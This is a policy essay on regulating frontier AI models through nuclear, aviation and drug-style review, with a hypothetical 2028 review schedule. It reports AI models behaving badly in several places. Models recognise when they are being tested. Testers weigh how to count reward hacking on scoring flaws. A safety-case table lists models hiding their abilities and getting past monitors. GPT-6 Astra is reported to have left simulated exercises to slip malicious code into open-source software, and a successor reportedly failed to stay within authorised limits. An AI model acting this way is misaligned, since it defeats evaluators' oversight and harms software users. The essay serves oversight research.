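Anthropic's 2026 releases followed a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different sets of safeguards. Anthropic covered their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a single system card in June and released Fable 5.1 less than three months later, on September 1.

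The number of reviews depends heavily on the definition.

| What counts as the design | What triggers a review | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and plan | The pre-training run | 1 |
| Any checkpoint used outside the testing team | The April, June and September weights | 3 |
| Released weights | The June weights and the September upgrade | 2 |
| Weights with system prompt and safeguards | The public release, the vetted version and the upgrade | 3, plus 1 for each later change to the prompt or safeguards |
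| Agent with its tools and permissions | All four versions | 4, plus 1 for each new tool or permission |
| Developer's safety process | The calendar | 1, if reviewers come every six months |
| EU guidelines | The pre-training run; later versions belong to the same model | 1 model, with continuing duties |
| California's SB 53 | The public release, and the other two versions supplied to customers if the developer considers them new or substantially modified | 1 to 3 public reports |
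| Executive Order 14409 | Whatever the developer chooses to submit | 0 to 4 |

Reviewing only the released weights takes just two reviews, but it can leave a serious gap even though it sounds thorough. The reviewers would not look at the April checkpoint, which hundreds of engineers used before the safeguards were ready. They would also have no reason to ask how the developer vets the security companies or what would stop one of them from sharing its account.

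A high count can make the work impossible. If the developer changed a tool or permission every week in the 13 weeks between June and September, the agent would need 17 reviews instead of four. At 30 days each, those would take 510 days if testers did them one after another.

A sensible definition of the design saves the most work on the vetted version. That version has the same weights as the public one, so testers who measured the model's hacking ability without safeguards in June would not need to measure it again. They would need to check only the removed safeguards and the people who get access. If the record covered only one complete product, they would have to start over.

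### Reviewing the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed avoiding most of these definitions by regulating the company. Their sample law would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimated that the United States had five to ten frontier developers at the time of the paper. Annual spending is easier for legislators to understand than a training run, and it changes less often than the models.

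The case for their approach rests on dangers that a review of one model cannot reveal. A spy might steal a training method from a company's servers, or a dishonest employee might sabotage its safety tests. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if a capable agent lacked knowledge of pathogens but could query a weaker model that had it. The developer might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI companies to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm.

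They also argued against making dangerous abilities the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. A company that spends $2 billion a year cannot escape a spending test by skipping an evaluation.

But a review of the company may miss the one model that matters. Boeing's certification unit had FAA approval but still worked from an outdated assessment of MCAS. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that bought, stole or downloaded a powerful model and removed its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan want less emphasis on rules for models and their uses, but accept that such rules have some role.

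The NRC certifies the AP1000 design and also licenses the company that will run each plant. A utility that wants anyone other than Westinghouse to supply the reactor must show that the supplier is qualified. The FRONTIER Act also partly combines regulation of the product with regulation of the company, because a developer comes under the law through its model and the company's size then determines its duties.

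For frontier AI, company-level review should cover security, staff, internal controls and the honesty of the testing. It could follow a regular schedule instead of waiting for a release. Officials would still need a record of each important model, since a well-run company can build a dangerous model.

### A change test for models

That record could begin with the hash of the weights and list the system prompt, the safeguards, the tools and permissions, the limit on thinking time, and the groups of users who have access. The developer would update it whenever any of these changed. Most updates would need no review. Following the AP1000 rule, the developer would have to go back to the agency before putting a change into use if it would:

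1. raise the model's ability on an agreed dangerous task by more than a set amount;
2. make an agreed safeguard fail noticeably more often;
3. give the model a tool, a permission or a group of users that the last review did not consider;
4. create a kind of misuse or failure that nobody has evaluated;
5. alter the method behind an agreed test result, unless the new method is at least as demanding or the agency has accepted it.

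A developer could apply the third test by reading its own plans, but the others usually require measurement. Each new set of weights would therefore have to go through a fixed set of automated evaluations before the developer decided whether the change needed a review. Company-level reviewers would check that the developer had run them all, since skipping one would be the easiest way to avoid discovering a reportable change. The fourth test would remain the weakest, because it depends on somebody thinking of the new danger.

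In the example, the June release would get a full review. The vetted version would get a short one under the third test, and the September upgrade would probably get one under the first or fourth. The research checkpoint would need a notice of internal use, and rewording a prompt would normally go into the record without a review.

The developer must compare each new version with the last one the agency fully reviewed. Suppose the agency allows a rise of up to five percentage points on a hacking test, and the reviewed model succeeds 20 percent of the time. Five upgrades of four points each would double the success rate to 40 percent, and each would pass if the developer compared it only with the previous version. The FAA addresses this problem by judging each change together with all the earlier ones.

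The Vogtle amendments show the risk of protecting too much detail. If the agency had to approve the exact wording of a system prompt, developers would need its permission to fix a spelling mistake. They also need to be able to tighten a safeguard within minutes of discovering an attack. An emergency category like the Pentagon's could let them do so at once and explain the change within a day or two. Loosening the safeguard again would still require the normal tests, because reviewers may have come to rely on the temporary fix.

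## Choosing what the developer must show

Nobody has agreed on the figures needed to decide when a changed model needs a new review, such as how many points its score on a hacking test may rise before the developer must return to the agency. Reviewers of reactors, aircraft and weapons have such figures, or at least written requirements, before they receive a product.

### Yardsticks for reactors and weapons

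The NRC judges reactors partly against general design criteria, which are qualitative requirements. One requires the emergency cooling system to work even if a single part fails while the plant has lost outside electricity.

Companies also submit a probabilistic risk assessment, an estimate of how often a design would have a serious accident. Analysts list the events that could start one, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each would happen. They multiply that frequency by the chance that the safety systems for that event would fail, then add up the results. The NRC's goals for a new design are core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. Westinghouse estimated that the AP1000 would have core damage about once in two million years.

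A low risk estimate is not enough for approval, because it covers only the failures that analysts understand well enough to include. NuScale's estimate was even lower, but the NRC left its steam generator problem open.

The NRC is still revising these standards. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that the new Part 53 route is optional and less prescriptive than the two older ones, which remain available. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that some commenters had found earlier drafts too rigid, and that the agency changed a proposal on health objectives. These objectives limit how much a plant may add to its neighbors' risk of death.

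For weapons, the military states the performance it needs, such as a minimum range, and testers measure the finished product against that requirement. The military can also change the requirement. In 2012, when estimates showed that one version of the F-35 would need more than the permitted 550 feet for a short takeoff, the Pentagon raised the limit to 600 feet.

### One in a billion

Aircraft makers must show that the worse a failure would be, the less often it can happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to manufacturers, gives a permitted average for each level of severity:

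| Severity | What the failure does | Permitted chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly reduces them; may injure people | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Seriously injures or kills a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Kills many people, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

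The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. New systems therefore had to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. The officials assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave one per billion flight hours for each.

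The guidance includes a worked example for an unnamed system on an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a catastrophe back to the sets of part failures that could cause it. The example has seven such sets. A part failure is called active if it is apparent when it happens, and hidden if it goes unnoticed until somebody checks the part.

In the first set, active part A1 fails once in 10 million hours, so its chance of failing during a flight is 2.5 in 10 million. Hidden part L1 fails four times in a million hours, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, so by the end of that interval the chance that it has failed is 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a billion per flight, or 10 in 10 billion. The table shows the same calculation for all seven sets.

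| Set | Parts that must fail | Chance of each | Catastrophes per 10 billion flights | Limits on hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 and L1 | 2.5 in 10 million; 4 in 1,000 | 10.00 | Not met |
| 2 | A2 and L3 | 5 in 100,000; 1 in 100,000 | 5.00 | Not met |
| 3 | A4 and L3 | 2.5 in 100,000; 1 in 100,000 | 2.50 | Not met |
| 4 | A4 and L5 | 2.5 in 100,000; 1 in 100,000 | 2.50 | Met |
| 5 | A2 and A5 | 5 in 100,000; 2.5 in a million | 1.25 | Do not apply, as neither failure is hidden |
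| 6 | A3 and L4 | 1.6 in a million; 1 in a million | 0.02 | Met |
| 7 | A2, L1 and L2 | 5 in 100,000; 4 in 1,000; 5 in 10,000 | 1.00 | Do not apply to three failures |
| Total | | | 22.27 | |

Dividing the total by 2.5 hours gives about 8.9 catastrophes per 10 billion flight hours. The limit is 10, so the system passes that part of the standard.

It still fails the test in the last column. When a hidden failure and one other could together cause a catastrophe, the chance that the hidden one is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. L1's chance is four times that. If the hidden part has already failed, the active failures that would then cause the catastrophe must happen no more than about once in 100,000 hours. A2 fails twice as often. A4 is exactly at the limit, but it shares hidden part L3 with A2, so the FAA adds their rates and both sets fail.

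An FAA engineer can therefore tell the company what is wrong and recognize an adequate fix. If mechanics checked L1 every 250 hours, its chance of being broken would fall to 1 in 1,000 and the first set would comply. If L3 tested itself before every flight, a failure could stay hidden for at most one flight and those limits would no longer apply to it. The engineer can also ask where each failure rate came from and whether one event, such as a fire, could break both parts at once.

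The FAA acknowledges the limits of this arithmetic. It accepts results up to about three times the catastrophic limit because the estimates are rough, and it rejects a result that meets the limit if experience suggests the failure can happen. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Manufacturers also have to classify each failure correctly in the first table. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation below catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond in time, so the single-failure rule did not stop it from relying on one sensor.

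Software is even harder to verify, because testers may be unable to try every state of a complex system. The FAA therefore accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. Engineers write down what the system must do and check the design against each requirement.

Correcting a flawed safety standard can take many years. The FAA's basic criteria date from 1970, and until recently they let the agency certify an airliner in which one hidden failure plus one more could cause a disaster. An expert group recommended consistent limits in May 2010. European regulators adopted them in January 2020, and the American rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024.

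### What a test of a model can show

Testers of frontier models have many measurements but few limits to compare them with. In a capability test, they give the model questions or tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and score the results. They also red-team the model. The developer then compares the findings with thresholds it wrote itself.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High in a dangerous field could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one rated Critical could open new ones. Company staff must judge whether a model's test scores fit those descriptions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. A company under more pressure could have decided from similar scores that the safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI's 2025 framework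 also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Testing alone also cannot prove that a failure is very rare. If a safeguard blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time on requests like those. To show a failure rate below one in a billion with the same confidence, they would need about three billion requests, all blocked. Aircraft engineers can calculate such low rates from the known failure rates of individual parts, but a model has no such parts.

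Suppose a developer tried the aircraft method anyway. The model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and a separate classifier misses 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But a single disguise, such as presenting the request as a chemistry exam, might fool both, and the true rate could then be close to 1 in 1,000. The FAA worries about linked failures too, but attackers deliberately search for them, which doesn't happen when a pump wears out. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the trick.

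Several results from 2026 show how quickly tests lose value. In February, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score near 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and acknowledged that the company's cyber tests could no longer track progress. Testers call such a test saturated. A perfect score establishes only a minimum for a model's ability, so a later model twice as dangerous would get the same score.

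Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In an open statement that NPR quoted, Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe that nobody is watching. Apollo Research now measures this awareness directly, including in its May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark, listed in its *Scheming research*. Aircraft rules offer little help here, because a wing bends the same way in a test rig whether or not anyone is watching.

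Cheating raises another problem, because testers have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, 15 of them by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program:

- If testers count those 15 as successes, the score is 60 percent.
- If they count them as failures, it is 45 percent.
- If they discard them, it is 45 out of 85, or 53 percent.

If the developer's threshold is 50 percent, the model crosses it under two of the three methods. None of the methods is obviously wrong, since exploiting the scoring program also takes some hacking skill. An agency would have to choose the method before anyone saw the scores.

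Short deadlines add to these problems. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results also become less reliable as testers move from a single model to systems of several agents working together.

The tests are still worth having. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of goals beyond the task itself. In July 2026 Apollo Research found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Such comparisons can help spot a sudden deterioration, but they don't measure the absolute level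 of risk, as the aircraft example does.

### One agency sets the cyber threshold and applies it

The government has one threshold of its own, the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

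Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She accepted that another assessor would add time and cost, but considered this manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. She also wanted NIST to publish the qualifications for the "trusted partners" that get models early.

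The FAA and the NRC also write the standards they apply, so the arrangement is not unusual. But a manufacturer can read the FAA's standards, comment on them and check the agency's calculations. At the NRC, outside experts on the advisory committee can question the staff's findings. The secrecy of the cyber benchmark removes those checks. Some of the secrecy is justified, because published test questions would help developers train models to pass and could teach attackers useful methods.

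The proposed assessors would help. They would be independent of the developers but not fully independent of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, and the NSA itself sponsors one of the centers Liu listed, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. CAISI staff with security clearances could also review the benchmark, and the NSA could publish the general method and error rate of its tests while keeping the questions secret.

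### A product with no intended use

Drug companies apply to sell a drug for a particular condition, and an airliner's certificate sets limits on weight, speed and altitude. Frontier models have no equivalent. The same model may help a student with algebra, write software for a hospital and find security holes in a bank's network. Critics argue that there is therefore no intended use to certify, and that approval "for general use" would not show whether the model is safe for a hospital's patients.

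This is a convincing argument against a general certificate of safety. The hospital needs tests of its own system, with its own staff and data, and a review of the underlying model cannot replace them.

An AI agency could certify models against a few severe harms instead of certifying each use. The FAA considers what a failure would do to the people on board, whatever the purpose of their trip. The AI agency could similarly ask whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, or can break into well-defended networks by itself. It could measure the help a novice gets with a controlled trial on harmless stand-in tasks. If 30 of 100 volunteers finish a task with the model and 10 of 100 finish it without, the model has tripled the success rate. Scientists can produce those numbers, but elected officials or an agency answerable to them would have to decide how much help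 is too much.

This approach works only for harms that somebody has thought of. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares red-teaming to financial stress tests. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a steep enough fall in house prices.

The second reply is to make the developer supply the missing description. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case for an AI model, the developer would state who can use the model, with which tools and safeguards, and argue that severe harm is unlikely under those conditions. Releasing a model to vetted security companies would require a different safety case from releasing it to the public, even if the weights were identical.

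Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched what such an argument could look like. A developer could rest it on any of three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot scheme | It fails tests of the skills that scheming requires | The model hides its abilities, or the tests leave out a skill |
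| It could scheme, but could not do serious harm that way | It fails at harmful tasks even when testers help it | It gets new tools after release |
| It could try to do harm, but the controls would stop it | Testers play the part of a hostile model and fail to get past the monitoring | The model finds a method that the testers missed |

Evidence that the model shares its developer's aims could support any of these claims. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that developers had not yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind them. The first claim has probably become harder to defend since 2024, because more capable models fail fewer tests.

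Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine intermediate training checkpoints, the tasks and rewards that shaped the model, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Training records could show that a model started behaving well only after engineers penalized it for getting caught, which the final tests might not reveal.

Safety cases can also end up merely confirming what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Reviewers of an AI safety case need the time and access to try to disprove it, or they will end up judging only how well it is written.

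An agency would do best to use both a list of severe harms and the developer's own case. The list would stop the developer from choosing only easy subjects, and the case would make the developer explain why its test results apply to the product people will use.

### What the drug comparison shows

Carpenter and Ezell studied the most common proposal, an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They defined approval regulation as compulsory testing and a veto, in which the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The veto gives companies a reason to test properly. It also encourages good behavior on every product, because a drug company's profits depend mostly on drugs not yet approved. That incentive would be strong for a frontier developer because its next model is usually only months away.

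They then listed the conditions that let the system work for drugs and found that frontier AI met few of them. The table also shows what has changed since then.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | Unclear, because developers and customers keep modifying models | EU guidelines define one model by its pre-training run; the US has no federal equivalent |
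| Harms that testers know how to measure | Liver damage and other familiar effects, counted in large trials | No established indicators of catastrophic risk | There are real incidents to study, but models are better at recognizing tests |
| Testing that the regulator can see | Companies register a drug before human trials | Companies share little, and document it inconsistently | Five developers have CAISI agreements, and embedded evaluators have started work, all voluntarily |
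| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers, doctors and police make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Large training runs need data centers that others could notice | The US reporting duty has ended; EU and California duties have begun |
| Rules the regulator can enforce | The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval | Doubtful, especially across borders | The EU can restrict a model or order its recall; Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act |

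Carpenter and Ezell considered enforcement and risk measurement the greatest obstacles. Enforcement has improved in Europe, but measurement has improved less because models have advanced along with the tests.

Congress built drug approval in stages as pharmacology and statistics developed. The first federal drug law, in 1906, gave officials no veto over ordinary drugs. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Even now the FDA struggles to enforce some of its demands. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed.

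An AI agency could learn in the same way and add its veto later. But the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, a weakness of this plan that Carpenter and Ezell also raised. Drug regulators often learned from disasters that killed people but left the country able to write a better law. For the few AI harms that might not allow a second attempt, the agency would need to set provisional limits before it had good evidence for them, and accept that some would turn out too strict and others too loose.

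## One model taken through a combined scheme

An agency with provisional limits would still have to apply them on a developer's timetable. The weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra illustrate how short that timetable can be.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the public

The table's dates from August 28 to September 3 come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The other dates come from press reports, including Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release* for the mathematics results and CBS News for the framework.

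| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1 | OpenAI publishes Astra's solutions to ten open mathematics problems |
| By early August | The White House finishes its confidential testing framework |
| August 7 | OpenAI warns that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra's cyber abilities, and pauses work on the model that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
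| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical, its first model at that level |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra to a limited set of organizations, with paying users to follow within days |
| September 29 | The press reports fuller results from British government testers |

OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first public warning. A full 30-day government review ending that day would have had to start on August 4, three days before the warning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI would ask government agencies to evaluate the model before deployment, so at least some of the testing probably had not yet happened. In remarks that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reported, Sam Altman called the administration's review productive but gave no dates or findings.

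More is public about what British officials saw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, for example by using fake identities to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected the model's behavior.

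The fuller results came out 26 days after release. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported a much higher rate than the 12 percent in OpenAI's system card. The two figures may count different behavior in different exercises, so the gap is not evidence that the model changed. Customers deciding in early September whether to connect Astra to their software had only the 12 percent figure.

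OpenAI decided on all of these pauses itself, but the government has more influence than the 2026 order suggests. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 in June, and that the commerce secretary wanted every relevant agency to test and approve it. Anthropic had already withdrawn access to two models because of a Commerce Department directive. Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and noted in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished.

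### A year with an imaginary model

Suppose a developer plans to train a model called Heron in 2028. Pre-training runs from March 1 to May 31, post-training starts in June, and the developer wants to release the model on October 10. Congress has made government access compulsory, and CAISI can halt work only on the grounds listed in the table's last column. Everything in the table is illustrative, including the hours, which count only government staff.

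| Date and step | Regime it comes from | Document handed over | Reviewers' hours | What would halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10: engagement before training | NRC pre-application talks | Pre-training file, with forecasts and a security plan | 200 | An incomplete file, or weak protection for the weights |
| February 14: agreed tests | FAA certification basis | List of tests, with versions and limits | 400 | A listed harm that no agreed test covers |
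| June 5: mid-training review | Defense design reviews | Forecast and actual scores after pre-training | 400 | Scores far above the forecast, until the developer revises its safeguards |
| July 10: notice of internal use | FAA experimental certificates | Hash of the checkpoint, with its users, tools and test results | 100 | Use by people or tools not listed in the notice |
| July 10 to October 20: assessors on site | NRC resident inspectors | Records on request | 1,200 | A serious finding, if CAISI then suspends internal use |
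| August 8: defect report | NRC Part 21 and the defense safety clause | First notice by August 11; written report by August 15 | 150 | The defect itself, until a fix passes its tests |
| September 5: access before release | The 2026 order and FAA flight tests | Final version, record of its safeguards and tools, and safety case | 1,600 | A failed limit or missing evidence; decision due October 5 |
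| November 13: change notice | AP1000 change rules | Updated record and new test results | 250 | An upgrade that needs a review, until the review ends |
| Total | | | 4,300 | |

The on-site figure is two people for 15 weeks at 40 hours a week. The release review is ten people for four weeks.

The June review gives CAISI the most useful warning. Suppose the developer forecast that Heron would pass 30 percent of an agreed set of hacking tasks, but it passes 55 percent. CAISI would learn this 127 days before the planned release, about five times as much notice as OpenAI gave about Astra. It could add a harder test for Heron and find testers with security clearances while the developer strengthened its safeguards.

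In August, engineers discover that their monitoring software does not cover anything Heron does through a newly added tool. The developer must report this mild defect even though it has harmed nobody. The on-site assessors can then check whether the fix works.

For most of the year, the developer keeps working while officials read. Its largest delay is the 30 days before release. The current framework may be stricter during that period. According to *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting by the conservative outlet The Blaze, company employees face limits on using a model during its review. These limits protect against accidents but give developers a strong reason to keep reviews short. Heron's developer, by contrast, could keep using the model internally with assessors present.

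The Blaze also reported that the framework exempts open-source models. Heron's scheme would need the opposite rule, because nobody can recall published weights.

### How many models CAISI could review

The NRC and the FAA take far longer over each product and have far more people.

| | NRC | FAA aircraft certification | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Thousands, across the agency | More than 1,000 | Far fewer than either |
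| Recent reviews | About 18 months for TerraPower's safety evaluation; 22 months for NuScale's second design | More than 5 years from first flight to certificate for the 737-10; about 8 years so far for Joby | Up to 30 days under the 2026 order |
| Who does most of the checking | NRC staff | Company employees and consultants acting for the FAA | CAISI's own testers, while private groups test separately |

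The companies spent much of the time in the first two columns on their own engineering, so reviewers' hours are a fairer comparison. NRC staff spent 43,000 hours on NuScale before the company applied, ten times the total reviewer hours for Heron.

CAISI's capacity depends on a staff number that is hard to pin down. Assume that each tester works 1,500 hours a year and spends half of them on reviews like Heron's. The other half goes on building tests, examining foreign models and inspecting companies. Each tester then has 750 hours for reviews, and a model needs between five and six testers' worth:

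- 20 testers could review three models a year;
- 40 could review almost seven;
- 80 could review almost 14.

If the five developers with CAISI agreements each trained two such models a year, the ten reviews would take 43,000 hours and need about 58 testers. That equals one NuScale pre-application effort every year. Congress could easily afford this, but hiring the people would be harder.

The busiest weeks would require more staff than the annual average. Claude Fable 5.1 came out only two days before Astra, and two release reviews at once would occupy 20 people. An agency with 40 testers, half of them kept on other work, would have nobody left to send to the companies' offices. CAISI could save some time by approving a developer's test methods once and accepting them for later models. But this would do little to shorten on-site assessment and release testing, which take 2,800 of the 4,300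 hours.

CAISI's record so far is encouraging but doesn't show much about whether it could handle this workload. It had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. If all of them followed the first company agreements of August 2024, CAISI averaged about two a month. But an evaluation may be a single set of tests, while Heron's review lasts most of a year.

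The agency has also lacked stable leadership. On August 13, six days after OpenAI warned about Astra, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had no permanent leader and that Collin Burns had been ousted in April, four days into the job.

### How the schedule compares with *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based mainly on the FAA's type certification, would cover any model trained with computing power above a high threshold. It sets out five phases, starting with ideation.

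| Phase | What the developer or regulator produces | Nearest step for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Training Authorization, which covers the model's details, timeline, expected abilities, and verified safety and security measures | Pre-training file |
| Training | Certification Basis and a plan of experiments, written jointly while the regulator monitors the run | Agreed tests and mid-training review |
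| Compliance showing and finding | Results for each requirement, then a deployment card with the legal conditions of use | Access before release |
| After deployment | Instructions for continued safety | Change notices and defect reports |

The main difference from *Certified Safe* is when the two sides agree on the tests. *Certified Safe* has them agree during training, when they know more about the model. Heron's developer and CAISI settle the list in February, before the developer has spent most of its money, and reopen it in June only if the forecast was badly wrong. Agreeing earlier gives the developer more certainty and makes it harder for either side to adjust a test to suit the results, but it works only if forecasts are fairly good. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints to learn how predictable training is, and a few years of June reviews would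 provide evidence of that.

*Certified Safe* is stricter about internal use, listing unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, as a major challenge to enforcement. Heron's staff may use the model from July after a notice, so some of them will work with a version that has not passed its final tests. The main protections against this risk are the limits on tools and the people on site.

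Two of the proposal's other challenges, writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them, apply fully to Heron. Heron's table allots 400 hours in February to designing the experiments, which is realistic only if most of the tests already exist.

### When the agency misses its deadline

Suppose a second developer also submits its final model on September 5, and CAISI has only ten testers free. Working a combined 400 hours a week, they need eight weeks for both reviews and finish on October 31, 26 days late.

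The law has to settle what happens on October 5. If Heron can go on sale by default, a slow agency loses its chance to stop the release, which is the danger in OpenAI's proposal for a fixed testing deadline. If the developer must wait, officials can block a model by doing nothing. Drug regulation has faced a similar choice. According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and after the thalidomide disaster Congress extended the limit to 180 days.

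A limited release would be a better default. Heron could go to a small group of vetted organizations on October 10, much as Astra did at first, while testers finished their work. CAISI could extend the deadline once, by a few weeks, if it published its reason.

If CAISI published the submission and decision dates, anyone could see a missed deadline. It would be harder to notice that testers had met the deadline by skipping work. Records could show this, for example if testers completed only 12 of 20 agreed tests or logged 600 hours instead of 1,600. Testers' own caveats also help, as when Apollo Research had three days with a near-final Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence either way. With every decision, CAISI should publish the number of tests completed and hours spent.

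### When the model changes after the review

Suppose the testers finish on time, but early customers complain that Heron refuses too many harmless requests. The developer trains the model a little more on October 8 and releases the new weights under the same name two days later.

Comparing hashes would expose the switch immediately, but only to someone with access to the company's servers, so Heron's assessors stay until ten days after release. Once they leave, CAISI would have to rely on change notices and on rerunning some agreed tests through an ordinary customer account. A sudden jump in the scores would be a reason to send the assessors back.

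A hash of the weights cannot reveal a change in safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of a security flaw, but 92 percent with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders. If Heron's developer moved thousands of customers to a similar setting, the weights would still match the reviewed ones exactly. The change would show up in the list of users and permissions, so the developer has to keep that list up to date.

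New products raise the same problem. On September 29, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. It was the sixth entry in the card's change log in under a month. Others added smaller models, reworded explanations and corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Heron's log would need to label each entry as a model change, a product change or a correction, because only the first two could need a review.

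An upgrade can also be worse than the version it replaces. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, but it withheld the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing the new version internally. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes a company safety executive as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized limits. If Heron's developer relied on old results for its November upgrade, anyone comparing the dates would see that the tests were older than the weights.
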